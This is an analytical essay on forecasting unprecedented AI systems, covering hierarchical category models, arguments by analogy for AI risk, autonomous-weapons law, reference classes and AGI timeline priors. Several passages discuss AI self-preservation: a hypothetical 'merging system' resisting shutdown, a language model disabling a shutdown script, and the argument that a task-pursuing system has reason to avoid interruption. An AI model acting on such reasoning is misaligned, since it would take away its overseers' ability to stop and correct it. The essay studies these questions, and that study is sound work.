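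A small calculation shows what the middle level does. Let b be the average share of black marbles in the stack. Let c be a number that is small when each bag tends to be a single colour and large when every bag resembles the stack as a whole. After one black marble from a new bag, the expected share of black marbles in that bag is

(cb + 1) / (c + 1)

If half the marbles in the stack are black, and the first marble drawn from a new bag is black, the probability that the next one is black depends on c. It is 95% if c is 0.1 and 55%, just above the stack's average, if c is 10. The difference comes entirely from experience with other bags, which is used to estimate c.

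People make this distinction too. Richard Nisbett and colleagues asked participants to imagine meeting a brown-skinned, obese member of the Barratos, an unfamiliar island tribe. Participants concluded that most Barratos were brown-skinned but gave a much lower estimate for obesity, often explaining that members of a tribe share a skin colour but differ in weight. The model of Kemp and colleagues reached similar conclusions from data about 20 invented tribes. When they fixed its middle level, it couldn't do this, because the data from those tribes no longer affected its prediction for a new one.

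An overhypothesis can support predictions about a system nobody has built. If one copy of the merging system misread dates because of a flaw in its program, an engineer would expect the other copies to misread them too. If one copy found a promising chemical, the engineer wouldn't expect the others to have that information until the next merge. Experience with many ordinary programs supports both expectations, because copies of a program share the program's files but differ in what has happened to them since they were copied.

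### Inventing a category

Jern and Kemp tested whether people apply overhypotheses when they make up a category. They showed 22 students four crystals of each of two types from an invented planet. The crystals varied in length, hue and saturation (the strength of the colour), but crystals of the same type had the same hue. In one condition longer crystals were more saturated, in another they were less saturated, and in a third length and saturation were almost unrelated. The students then used sliders to produce six crystals of a third type from the same planet.

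Most students kept the relation they had seen. Within the categories they invented, the correlation between length and colour strength averaged 0.70 in the first condition, −0.71 in the second and 0.22 in the third. They also kept the hue nearly constant within the new category. A hierarchical model, which estimates what the known categories have in common and then generates a new one, predicted these results. A model that treated each category separately did not, because it could not use the first two categories to generate the third.

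A student could have got the same result by copying an old category and duplicating some of its crystals. To rule this out, Jern and Kemp ran a second version with 23 students, in which all the examples were short and the new crystals had to be long, or the reverse. Most students still preserved the relation, although less consistently than before.

Conaway and Austerweil (2017), in *PACKER*, argue that this account leaves out contrast. Their model, whose name stands for "Producing Alike and Contrasting Knowledge using Exemplar Representations", scores each candidate for membership of a new category:

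score = γ × (similarity to the new category's members) − (1 − γ) × (similarity to members of known categories)

Similarity falls off exponentially with distance, and people are more likely to produce candidates with higher scores. The number γ (gamma) sets how much people try to make the new category's members resemble one another rather than differ from the known categories. At 1 they would only do the first, and at 0 only the second.

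To test the model, Conaway and Austerweil showed 122 online participants a category of squares called "Alpha" and asked them to produce four squares for another category, "Beta". The squares varied in size and shade, so each can be plotted on a grid. Half the participants saw Alpha squares from the middle of the grid, and the other half from the middle of the bottom edge. The instructions allowed the Beta squares to be quite similar or quite different. Of the 61 people who saw the middle category, 46 put at least one Beta square in the bottom row, compared with 24 of the 61 who saw the bottom category. The squares that people produced most often were as far as possible from Alpha. The best-fitting value of γ was 0.469, so avoiding Alpha mattered slightly more than making the Beta squares alike. On a standard score for comparing models, where lower is better, PACKER got 3474 and a hierarchical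 model got 3972.

That comparison favours PACKER, because Conaway and Austerweil designed the experiment to detect contrast. Jern and Kemp's model concerns the internal pattern of a new category and places it at random. Also, participants in the squares experiment knew only one category, which provides little information about what categories have in common. People may well keep the usual internal pattern while moving the new category away from the old ones. Conaway and Austerweil leave it to later work to test whether PACKER can also explain the crystal results.

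Both studies describe how people invent categories, and real kinds may not differ from known ones in the same way. For example, a new species of beetle can be almost identical to a known one. People's tendency to contrast new categories with known ones may help explain why some assume that an AI must lack whatever humans have, though neither study tested this.

### A worked prediction

Suppose a collector knows three species of beetle, with average lengths of 40, 50 and 60 millimetres. Within each species, lengths have a standard deviation of 5 millimetres, so about two thirds of the beetles are within 5 millimetres of their species' average. The collector then receives a photograph of a beetle from a fourth species. The photograph doesn't show scale, but the beetle looks most like the 60-millimetre species. How long is it?

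To keep the calculation simple, treat the three averages as known exactly. Assume also that the averages of different species have a variance of 100 (the square of a standard deviation of 10), and that the collector had no earlier opinion about the overall average. The best estimate of the overall average is then 50, and three sources of uncertainty add up:

| Source of uncertainty | Variance |
|---|---|
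| The overall average, estimated from only three species | 100/3, about 33 |
| How far the new species' average is from the overall average | 100 |
| How far an individual beetle is from its species' average | 25 |
| Total | about 158 |

The square root of 158 is about 12.6, so the prediction is 50 millimetres with a standard deviation of 12.6. If the collector instead files the beetle under the species it most resembles, the prediction becomes 60 with a standard deviation of 5. The collector would then be 95% sure that the length is between 50 and 70 millimetres. By the first calculation, the length of a beetle of a new species has only about a 44% chance of falling in that range.

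The choice of 60 is easier to defend than the choice of 5. If species that look alike also tend to be similar in length, the photograph is evidence about length, and a fuller model would move the prediction from 50 towards 60. But the standard deviation of 5 measures differences among members of a species this beetle doesn't belong to.

When the collector doesn't know whether the beetle belongs to a new species, both parts of the problem matter, and even a modest chance of a new species makes the prediction noticeably less precise. Suppose there is a one in six chance that the species is new, as in the earlier example with α at 0.5, and that otherwise the beetle belongs to the 60-millimetre species. The combined prediction is about 58 millimetres, with a standard deviation of 7.8.

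### When only one kind is known

The beetle calculation took the variance between species as given. A real collector would have to estimate it from the three averages. Their variance happens to be 100, but an estimate from only three numbers is unreliable. Allowing for this with the standard formula widens the 95% range for the average length of a fourth species from about 27 to 73 millimetres to about 0 to 100. If the collector knew only the 50- and 60-millimetre species, the range would run from −55 to 165, which includes impossible negative lengths.

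With a single known species there is nothing to estimate from, because one average has no spread. The collector has to assume a figure, and the assumption determines the result. Here are the predictions for a beetle from a second species when the only known species averages 50 millimetres:

| Assumed standard deviation between species | Predicted length | Standard deviation of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
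| 2 mm | 50 mm | 5.7 mm |
| 10 mm | 50 mm | 15 mm |
| 50 mm | 50 mm | 71 mm |

Measuring another thousand beetles of the known species wouldn't help the collector choose between these rows.

Reasoning about artificial researchers has the same problem, because until recently humans were the only kind of researcher anyone had observed. Nearly all human researchers want to go on living. Perhaps any mind that can do research will want this, or perhaps minds of the same kind are mostly alike in this respect but one kind can differ from another. Similarly, someone who has seen only one bag of marbles, all of them black, can't tell whether all marbles are black or whether each bag has a single colour that may differ from the next bag's. The two possibilities lead to very different predictions about the next bag, and about whether the merging system would mind being switched off.

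The rule for the chance of a new kind also becomes less reliable here. When everything seen so far belongs to one kind, Zabell's derivation requires a third number besides θ and α. Among Navarro and Kemp's participants, those who had seen just one object called the next one "new" more often than the models could easily explain. Navarro and Kemp suspect that participants thought they had to spot a difference between two pictures, but they didn't test this explanation.

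### Designed systems are not random draws

Both types of prediction assume that the next kind comes from the same source as the earlier ones, and both ignore the order in which kinds appeared. These assumptions fit insects in a trap fairly well but fit AI systems poorly, because developers study what already exists before deciding what to build. They may copy a successful design or deliberately try to build a system that does something no earlier one could.

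Suppose that 40, 50 and 60 are the test scores of three successive generations of AI systems instead of the lengths of beetles. The hierarchical calculation still gives 50 for the fourth generation, although anyone who looked at the order would expect a score nearer 70. A better statistical model could include the trend, but it would then rely on the assumption that developers will keep improving their systems at the same rate.

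Knowledge of how a system works can be more useful than a count of earlier kinds. Navarro and Kemp mention Mendeleev, who used the regular relationships among the chemical elements to predict new ones and their properties. Jern and Kemp cite Tiktaalik, a fossil species that evolutionary biologists had predicted by imagining an animal that would fill the gap between aquatic and land animals. Neither Mendeleev nor the biologists treated the next discovery as a random draw from the known kinds. An engineer would likewise learn more about when the merging system's copies merge from a design document than from any average over existing software.

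The estimate also depends on what counts as one observation. Suppose an analyst lists 200 releases of AI models and sorts them into five kinds. With θ at 1 and α at 0.5, the chance that the next release is a new kind is 1.7%. A second analyst, looking at the same history, thinks releases based on the same design shouldn't count separately, and lists only five designs, each of a different kind. The same formula now gives 58%. For the insects, the trap determined what counted as one observation, but there is no such convention for AI systems. It is also unclear whether kinds of AI are more like occupations, which may keep multiplying, or like numbers of limbs, which are limited. A great many designs are possible, but developers might settle on a few that work well.

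### Do animals, companies and present AI systems count?

Instead of relying on a single known category, we can consider others as well. Animals pursue goals, companies carry out long projects with changing staff, and present AI systems can run as many copies. These cases can reveal links between properties that hold in humans but not elsewhere. For example, a worker honeybee will sting a mammal to defend the hive and die as a result. This gives us reason to be less sure that every part of a purposeful system protects itself, and so less sure that a copy of the merging system would.

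But these kinds can only help to estimate a spread if they share something measurable, as all beetles have a length. It is much less clear what a dog struggling at the vet's, a company fighting closure in court and a language model disabling a shutdown script have in common. If an analyst scored all three from 0 to 10 for "resistance to shutdown", the spread would depend heavily on how the analyst assigned the scores. Working speed or the number of copies would be easier to compare.

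The extra categories are also less independent than they look. Animals share ancestors, and natural selection has favoured those that survived long enough to reproduce, so a thousand species may provide little more evidence about self-preservation than a few. Companies consist of people with their own interests, and language models learned from human writing, so neither is independent of humans. Kinds with a common origin usually differ less than unrelated kinds. If their common origin accounts for 80% of the variance in some property, the variance among them will on average be a fifth of the variance among unrelated kinds. An analyst who used that smaller variance to predict a system with a different origin would be far too confident.

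Present AI systems probably deserve the most weight on questions about copying, hardware and training, since the merging system would have these in common with them. They are a weaker guide to its aims. Developers train many leading language models in similar ways on similar text, so models from five companies might count as only one or two kinds. A developer could also train the merging system quite differently.

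No way of choosing the list of kinds is neutral, but an analyst can see how much the choice matters by repeating the calculation with several plausible lists, such as ones that add honeybees, companies or language models. If the predicted chance that the system resists shutdown changes from "very likely" to "probably not", the analyst should publish the whole range and explain which list produced each end.

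## How arguments by analogy work and where they fail

An analyst who knows of too few kinds of system for a calculation can still compare a new system with one of them and argue by analogy. The analyst notes that a familiar thing, the source, resembles the new thing, the target, in certain respects, and concludes that the target shares some further property of the source. People who debate advanced AI have compared it with aliens, octopuses, nuclear weapons and the sorcerer's apprentice. Analogies have led scientists to discoveries, but also to errors such as the belief that the moon has seas.

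### The form of the argument

The philosopher Paul Bartha sets out the form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). In slightly simpler words, it runs:

1. The source and the target share certain properties, P.
2. The source also has a property Q.
3. Therefore the target has Q, or something similar to Q.

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued in this way for life on other planets. The philosopher Mary Hesse, whose 1966 book on analogies in science shaped most later work, would have put his argument in two columns:

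| | Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known | orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| Known | has a moon | has moons |
| Known | turns on its axis | turns on its axis |
| Inferred | supports life | may support life |

Each row compares the two planets. Each column lists properties of one planet, and the argument depends on how those properties are connected. Reid's list gives no reason to think that having a moon or turning on an axis helps produce life.

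Bad arguments can follow the three steps exactly, just as good ones do. Through his telescope, Galileo saw changing patterns of light and dark on the moon that resembled the shadows of mountains on Earth, and the moon does have mountains. It also has large depressions that resemble seas, but they contain no water. The philosopher of science John Norton lists more failures of this kind in *The Material Theory of Induction*. Lines on Mars looked like canals but were not. Sound waves and water waves both need something to travel through, so physicists wrongly assumed that light waves did too and called the medium the ether.

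Counting similarities isn't enough to judge an analogy, because some of them are irrelevant. In an example devised by the philosopher Peter Achinstein, "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "has the same length as", applied to line segments. For instance, if one swan matches a second in colour and the second matches a third, the first matches the third, and the same goes for lengths. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that line segments of the same length do too, however many logical similarities the two relations share.

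### The connection between P and Q

In the swan example, nothing connects P to Q. Hesse required the source's properties to be causally related, so that P tends to bring about Q, and she rejected an analogy once anyone showed that the target lacked an essential part of this relation. Her second rule explains why the comparison between heat and a fluid failed. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid would, and the comparison helped physicists describe how it spreads. But the total amount of a fluid stays the same as it flows, whereas physicists found that heat can turn into work.

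Requiring a causal relation is sometimes too strict. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect researchers had seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound would relieve pain as morphine does, and later tests showed that it did. The curved tail was a reliable sign of a pain-relieving drug, even though it didn't cause the relief.

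Bartha therefore allows other kinds of connection. He asks for a clear link between P and Q in the source, which can be a cause, a correlation or a mathematical proof, and for some reason to think the same kind of link could exist in the target. In one of his examples, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, which suggests that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area.

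To find out, we can look at why the square wins. A rectangle's area is the product of its two sides, and fixing the perimeter fixes their sum. Two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. In a box with sides a, b and c, fixing the surface area fixes the sum of the three different faces, ab + bc + ca. The product of those faces is

(ab)(bc)(ca) = (abc)²

which is the square of the volume. Three positive numbers with a fixed sum also have the largest product when they are equal, so the cube wins. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways, but none of the differences affects this reasoning.

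Norton doubts that any general test can separate good analogies from bad ones. He thinks each analogy depends on a particular fact about the target, which people have to discover by investigating it. Galileo tracked points of light that appeared in the dark part of the moon, grew, and joined the bright part as the sunlight advanced. He concluded that they were peaks the sunlight reached early, and used the geometry of a straight ray to calculate that the tallest was about four miles high. On Norton's reading, the inference depends on the fact that the patterns are shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight. The earth is only a convenient illustration, and Galileo could equally have described a person turning towards a lantern, whose nose lights up before the rest of the face. The risky step was assuming that nothing else, such as vapour bending the light, produced the same patterns.

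Bartha objects that Norton's approach gives little guidance when the common fact is unclear, as it was for Reid, or when it is the very thing people hope to establish. This seriously limits the approach for AI, since nobody can observe a system that doesn't exist yet. But Bartha and Norton both focus on whatever links the properties rather than on overall resemblance, so in practice they differ less than they might seem to.

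An analogy can give a conclusion weak or strong support. Charles Darwin said that his comparison between animal breeding and nature made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree". That was enough to make the idea worth testing against a large number of facts. An analogy that justifies testing an idea may still be much too weak to justify a forecast.

### Shared relations and shared appearances

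Electricity in a wire has little in common with water in a pipe to look at, yet engineers can reason from one to the other:

voltage difference = current × resistance

pressure difference = rate of flow × a constant

In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the psychologist Dedre Gentner defines analogy by the relations two things share. Their parts may look nothing alike, as long as the parts of each relate to one another in the same way. She also found that people prefer to match whole systems of connected relations, especially causal ones, over isolated facts.

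People are much worse at thinking of analogous cases than at using them. Gentner describes a 2015 experiment by Trench and Minervino, who asked participants to make a persuasive argument by comparing a situation with something else. Each situation matched the plot of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also looked like the film on the surface, 70% of participants used the film in their argument. When only the underlying relations matched, 30% did. This resembles Ward's finding that people who invent an alien start from an animal that comes to mind easily. Experts in a field are better at recalling cases that share only relations, but nobody is an expert yet on AI systems that haven't been built.

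Surface similarity is sometimes a good guide, because things that look alike often work alike. A close match of relations can still mislead. For example, someone might argue that simple organisms might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Present-day Mars is very cold, like Antarctica, so it is a closer match than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold makes life less likely, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars. Bartha uses this case against Gentner's early theory, which rated analogies by their structure alone.

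### Four analogies for advanced AI

Four comparisons come up repeatedly in arguments about whether advanced AI will be dangerous. The table lists the comparisons to dogs and to children separately because different connections support each one.

| Source | P (shared) | Q (inferred) | Connection in the source | Unsupported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superior alien species | more capable than humans, and not human | its aims conflict with ours | its aims come from a history we had no part in | nobody has observed an alien, and AI has a history with us |
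| Chimpanzee raised by people | gentle while young and weak | dangerous when grown | inherited tendencies appear with age, whatever the upbringing | that an AI has tendencies its training leaves untouched |
| Evolution and its products | a process selects for one result | the products want other things | selection acts on behaviour, and several motives can produce the same behaviour | how far an AI's aims would depart from what its training rewards |
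| Domesticated dog | people select for good behaviour | friendly as an adult | breeders keep animals with a gentle inherited temperament | that selection works once the system is more capable than its breeders |
| Child | learns from people | comes to share their basic values | upbringing works on inherited human capacities | that an AI has anything like those capacities |

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that building superior AI is a bit like inviting a superior alien species to come and serve us forever. The premise about aliens is weak because no alien has ever been available for study, so the arguer has to imagine the source before comparing anything with it. This leaves only the general claim that a mind with a separate history may want different things, which is reasonable but applies less clearly to an AI that learned from human writing. Some people defend the comparison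 as an expression of ignorance, since one can imagine friendly aliens as easily as hostile ones, but many listeners will still think of invaders from a film.

The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra has compared training an AI with raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming at first and still maul its owner as an adult. The inference holds for chimpanzees because upbringing doesn't change their genes. But training sets the numbers that make up a model, so it is closer to changing the genes than to bringing up an animal that already has them. Anyone making the argument therefore needs evidence that training creates something dangerous or leaves it in place. Another argument is that humans decide the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so an AI more intelligent than us would decide ours. Intelligence explains how humans could take control but not why they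 wanted the chimpanzees' land, and an AI would need some such aim too.

The comparison with evolution is the most useful of the four, because it describes a process that people can look for in AI training. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on more of their genes, but the humans it produced mostly care about other things, and many use contraception. Nate Soares, who also works on AI risk, expects that when an AI suddenly becomes far more capable, its good behaviour will similarly turn out to be shallow. The analogy seems to hold in part, because when developers reward a model for its answers, the reward doesn't depend on why the model gave them.

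Quintin Pope, a critic of counting arguments, objects that the analogy between evolution and AI training has the wrong structure. The fear about AI is that a system trained in one environment will behave differently in another. But no individual grew up on the ancient savannah and then moved to a modern city. Each person learns from their own surroundings, so ancient and modern humans are more like two separate training runs. A defender of the analogy replied that our genes are the most fixed thing about us and are almost entirely the product of ancestral environments. Both points seem right about different parts of a person. For example, the taste for sugar is largely inherited, while the ability to read is learned. Anyone relying on the analogy first needs to know whether an AI's aims are more like the taste for sugar or the ability to read.

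Analogies to dogs and children support the opposite conclusion. Developers select among models for pleasant behaviour, much as breeders select dogs, but breeders had thousands of years and could always overpower a dog that turned out badly. Children learn from the people around them, but they start with human capacities for attachment and fear, and it is unclear how much of how they turn out depends on these.

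### When an analogy stands in for an argument

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, argued in 2024 that people constantly mistake comparisons like these for arguments. He collected ten, including an unseen actress who plays a friendly character and an engineered virus that escapes. In his view, we learn almost nothing from them about how real AI systems will behave, but they make it seem that the speaker has a specific and credible model of those systems.

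Barnett's other complaint is that people choose their analogies selectively. He asked why Cotra had picked a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have served equally well. One chimpanzee is enough to show that an animal's early behaviour can mislead its owner, but to show that this is likely with AI, Cotra would need a reason to prefer the chimpanzee to the dog. Similarly, someone who argues from evolution should explain why learning within a single human lifetime is a worse comparison.

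Barnett thinks analogies are useful for explaining a new concept or conveying a picture, but that neither use makes them evidence. An analogy can provide some evidence when it is one of a set of cases used to estimate a frequency, but only if the person making the estimate has looked for all the relevant cases, including unwelcome ones.

Barnett also wrote that he expects AIs to be born into our society, that people will shape them to fill human roles, and that they will offer friendship to hundreds of millions. One critic pointed out that this description implicitly compares AIs to children. In the critic's view, the prospect of AIs being everywhere and interacting with us constantly sounds comforting only because the word "born" and the talk of social integration have already made them seem like our offspring. The same facts would sound alarming if the description had started from an inscrutable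 machine. Barnett answered that he was being deliberately evocative in that section, which was separate from the rest of the post, and was not presenting an argument. He then added a paragraph to the post to make this clearer. The exchange still shows how easily a writer can introduce an analogy without stating it.

More broadly, the critic argued that listeners can see and challenge the assumptions behind an open comparison of AI to an alien, but may take a passage for a technical forecast if the comparison is hidden in its verbs. A related reply was that calling a forecast a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends", as Barnett did, also assumes that the future will resemble the past in some chosen respect, though less visibly than an analogy does.

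Another commenter worried about what would happen if analogies became disreputable, since even mild social disapproval can make people abandon a form of argument, including in cases where it would have worked. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields with vibrating strings, and the comparison is reasonable even though a field cannot be plucked. Objections to an analogy should address the particular point it is used to make.

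These replies weaken the case for avoiding analogies, but they don't address the complaint that people use them selectively. Barnett reported that comparing AI with domesticated animals drew far more objections in his circles than comparing it with aliens. One reader attributed this to the stakes, since wrongly expecting safety could be fatal, while wrongly expecting disaster mostly causes delay. That may be a good reason for cautious policy, but it isn't evidence that AI will behave more like aliens than like domesticated animals.

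A third reader suggested pairing each analogy with a plausible rival and explaining which is better. Besides balancing the discussion, this can lead to a more precise question than either analogy would alone. For example, people have raised both chimpanzees and golden retrievers from birth, and the adults differ greatly, so being raised by people cannot be what makes an animal safe. The obvious difference is that breeders selected the dog's ancestors for temperament. The corresponding question about AI is what developers select for and whether that selection reaches the causes of behaviour.

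### Analogies in the law of war

In law, the choice of analogy can decide a case. Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, examines weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input. Lawyers tend to treat such a system as either a weapon or a combatant, and the rules differ. The law of weapons deals mainly with design and capabilities, because a weapon is itself lawful or unlawful, while the law of combatants regulates conduct through training and punishment.

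International law requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish soldiers from civilians. When Crootof wrote, a commander could respect this distinction while using an autonomous system, for example by choosing where to deploy it, but the system could not draw the distinction itself. The same system was therefore lawful if treated as a weapon but unlawful if treated as a combatant, because a combatant has to be able to tell soldiers from civilians.

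Both sides of the debate over banning killer robots switch between comparing them to soldiers and comparing them to weapons. Supporters of a ban say the robots lack mercy, as if they were soldiers, and then cite earlier weapons bans to show that a ban could work. Opponents say the robots are weapons like any others, and then praise them as if they were soldiers, for never being tired or vengeful. Crootof admits that she did this herself in earlier work.

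She also considers two less common sources, which at first look more promising:

| Comparison | What it gets right | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | people build it, deploy it and can often take control of it | it understates how independently the system acts |
| Combatant | it selects and attacks targets | it overstates that independence |
| Child soldier | it may act unpredictably, and cannot have the intent that a war crime requires | the law bans child soldiers to protect the children |
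| Animal | the same | hardly any law on animals in war exists |

All four analogies also suggest that an autonomous weapon is a single body in one place, but it might be malware or a network of sensors and robots. Crootof concludes that some questions need new law.

Later writers have attacked the comparison between autonomous weapons and combatants on other grounds. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges critics who fault these systems for lacking human understanding or compassion. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the duty to spare civilians limits when and where commanders may use autonomous weapons but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. This argument puts the duty on the commander, as the law of weapons would, but leaves open what to do when a system acts in a way no commander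 foresaw.

Crootof thinks that analogy sometimes works in law. In a piece for Just Security, an online journal, she notes that comparisons with physical space helped to persuade governments that international law applies to what they do in cyberspace. Her best example is a self-driving truck. A court can treat the truck as a vehicle when deciding whether speed limits apply to it, but may do better to treat it as a driver or an employee when deciding who pays if it hits a car. These comparisons don't conflict, because the court uses each one to settle a single question, for a stated reason.

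It is less clear that analogies change public opinion on policy. Hou and colleagues found almost no effect from human-like wording, but they did not test one analogy against another. To do that, an experimenter could describe the same system as a weapon to some readers and as a soldier to others, then ask whether they support a ban. In court, the analogy matters even if it changes nobody's feelings, because it determines which rules apply.

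### AI as a cultural technology

Most of these comparisons treat an AI as something that acts. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) think this is a mistake for large language models and similar systems, and instead compare them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A price condenses many facts about production into one number, and buyers can act on it without knowing those facts. A language model similarly condenses a vast amount of human writing, and people can then rearrange the result, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application indirectly draws on thousands of earlier applicants.

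The argument fits the form well. P is condensing information on a large scale, and Q is a set of social effects that historians and economists have already studied. Condensing always drops details, and people who rely on the summary can miss what it leaves out. Before the 2008 crisis, for example, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market. Language models are likely to be most accurate about situations that are common in their training data and least accurate about rare ones, so heavy use of them might make a culture more uniform. Another effect is conflict over profit. Writers and publishers have always needed each other while disagreeing about who should get the profit, and the companies that own large models are in a similar dispute with the people whose work they trained on. For these effects, the connection between P and Q is explicit and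 seems to hold in the target.

Farrell and colleagues also claim that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that making them bigger will not change this. Farrell and Shalizi repeat the point in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. The analogy cannot establish this, because a model that resembles a library catalogue in one respect may still resemble an agent in another. Bureaucracies, one of their own examples, process information and also give orders.

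Farrell and colleagues also argue that people revise their picture of the world as evidence comes in and set themselves new goals, while a language model only samples likely text and has no conception of truth. This describes a model answering a question better than it describes one connected to software tools and given a long task. Agent swarms also delegate work, which card catalogues do not do. Farrell and colleagues accept that future systems might be agents, but they treat this as a separate debate. The merging system would belong to both debates because it both summarises and acts. Its users might also call it a tool, but how well that comparison has worked for language models is a separate question.

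### What survives for the merging system

If we ask about one property at a time and check the connection, several comparisons are useful for the merging system:

| Source | Property that carries over | Why the connection holds |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers who edit copies of the same file | changes can conflict when the copies are merged | each copy changes without seeing the changes in the others |
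| A field of genetically identical potatoes | one weakness can affect every copy | all copies have the weakness from the start |
| A research team | extra workers eventually stop speeding up the work | some steps need the result of an earlier step, whoever does it |
| A company | people it harms can be paid from assets held in its name | payment requires assets, not lasting aims |
| A market price | rare details can disappear in the summary | the summary holds less than the facts behind it |

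Two of these comparisons depend on conditions that the description doesn't specify. The comparison with a company works only if the law lets the system own property, and the comparison with a price works only if merging condenses what the copies learned instead of storing all of it. None of the comparisons extends to other features. For example, members of a research team compete for credit because each has a separate career, but the copies don't have separate careers.

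Comparing the merging system to a person shows only that the system has a reason to avoid being switched off halfway through a task. People resist death partly because evolution gave them a wish to live, and nothing in the description of the system corresponds to that. But people also dislike interruptions because an interrupted job stays unfinished. That reason requires only a current aim, so it applies to the system during a task. The analogy can't establish whether the system would act on it, which would depend on how its developers built and trained it.

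## Base rates and causal models

An analogy can't show how likely the merging system is to resist being switched off. A forecaster can estimate that likelihood from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened. The alternative is to build a causal model, an account of a system's parts and how they act on each other, and derive the system's behaviour from it. Both methods are hard to apply to an unprecedented system, because there are few similar cases to count and nobody has watched the parts work together. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated which method to trust for an AI that improves itself. Their blog posts became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), in which "foom" means very rapid self-improvement.

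### One case, many base rates

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to predict a new one. Every case belongs to many reference classes. The logician John Venn gave an example in the nineteenth century. Suppose that nine in ten English people who move to Madeira become less healthy there, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis who move there get better. If John Smith is English and has tuberculosis, the two rates support opposite conclusions about whether he should go, even though both are accurate.

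The obvious solution is to look up English people with tuberculosis. But the more precisely we describe a case, the fewer past cases match it. Suppose a company promises to finish the merging system within a year, and a forecaster has these (made-up) records:

| Reference class | Past projects | Finished on time | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large software projects | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| This company's projects | 40 | 24 | 60% |
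| Projects that needed a new method | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| This company's projects that needed a new method | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Merging systems | 0 | 0 | none |

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That could be the company's own projects, with a 60% success rate, or projects that needed a new method, with a 10% success rate, since neither class contains the other. Only two projects belong to both classes, and one success in two attempts is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

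Philosophers usually treated this as a problem for defining probability as frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it also affects other definitions, including probability as degree of belief, because a reasonable person still has to decide which facts about John Smith should guide the belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees that, however we define probability, the hard question is which objective considerations should constrain our beliefs.

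The problem is less serious for someone who makes many predictions at once. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), statistical methods can then reduce it efficiently, although they can't solve it for a single case. An insurer who puts some drivers in an unsuitable class will notice from thousands of claims and can correct the mistake, but nobody can do this for the first AI of its kind.

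### The trouble with "outside view"

Many forecasters call a prediction from a reference class the "outside view" and a prediction from the details of the case the "inside view". The outside view has a good reputation, partly because people who plan a project in detail tend to underestimate how long it will take, and using the record of similar projects corrects for this.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, complained in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people had begun to use "outside view" for much more than comparison with a reference class. They applied it to extending a trend, deferring to a survey of experts, averaging several methods by feel, and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. People called Ajeya Cotra's well-known forecasting model both an outside view and an inside view. Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference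 class. This loose usage meant people could present a hunch as if it had the track record of a much better method. He recommended dropping both terms and naming the method instead.

Kokotajlo's post opens with someone claiming that people had to use the outside view to understand AI takeoff because nobody had ever seen one. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since a reference class would be far more useful if there had been earlier takeoffs to count.

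One reviewer objected that misuse is no reason to give up a term, since people also misuse words like "truth", and that remembering the outside view had often improved the reviewer's own judgments. Another reader still used "outside view" and "inside view" for the difference between looking at patterns and looking at mechanisms. That difference is real, but "reference class" and "causal model" express it more clearly. They also make it easier for a listener to ask which cases are in the class or which parts are in the model.

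### Predicting something that has never happened

An event that has never happened can still happen, as with the discovery of a new species. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered the reverse problem, in which an event has happened every time so far. If all we know is that the sun has risen on each of N days, his rule of succession gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2) that it will rise tomorrow, as if we had also seen one extra day with a sunrise and one without.

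Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, adapted this rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He treated each year of AI research as a trial that might have produced AGI. Let p be the chance of success in the first trial. We can represent p as one imaginary success in 1/p imaginary trials, so a p of 1/300 means one success in 300. After n real failures there is one success in n + 1/p trials, and the chance that the next year succeeds is

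1 / (n + 1/p)

To find the chance of success within m more years, we first work out the chance that all m fail. Write N for n + 1/p. The chance that the next year fails is (N − 1)/N. If it does, the chance that the following year also fails is N/(N + 1), because there has been one more trial. Multiplying these chances for all m years gives

(N − 1)/N × N/(N + 1) × … × (N + m − 2)/(N + m − 1) = (N − 1)/(N + m − 1)

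since each denominator except the last cancels the next numerator. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of success within m years:

m / (n + 1/p + m − 1)

Researchers usually date the start of AI as a field to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which makes 70 yearly trials by 2026. If none of them produced AGI in Davidson's sense, the formula gives:

| First-trial probability p | Chance of AGI in the first 70 years, as judged in 1956 | Chance in the next year, after 70 failures | Chance in the next 10 years |
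|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 98.6% | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| 1/100 | 41% | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 19% | 0.3% | 2.6% |

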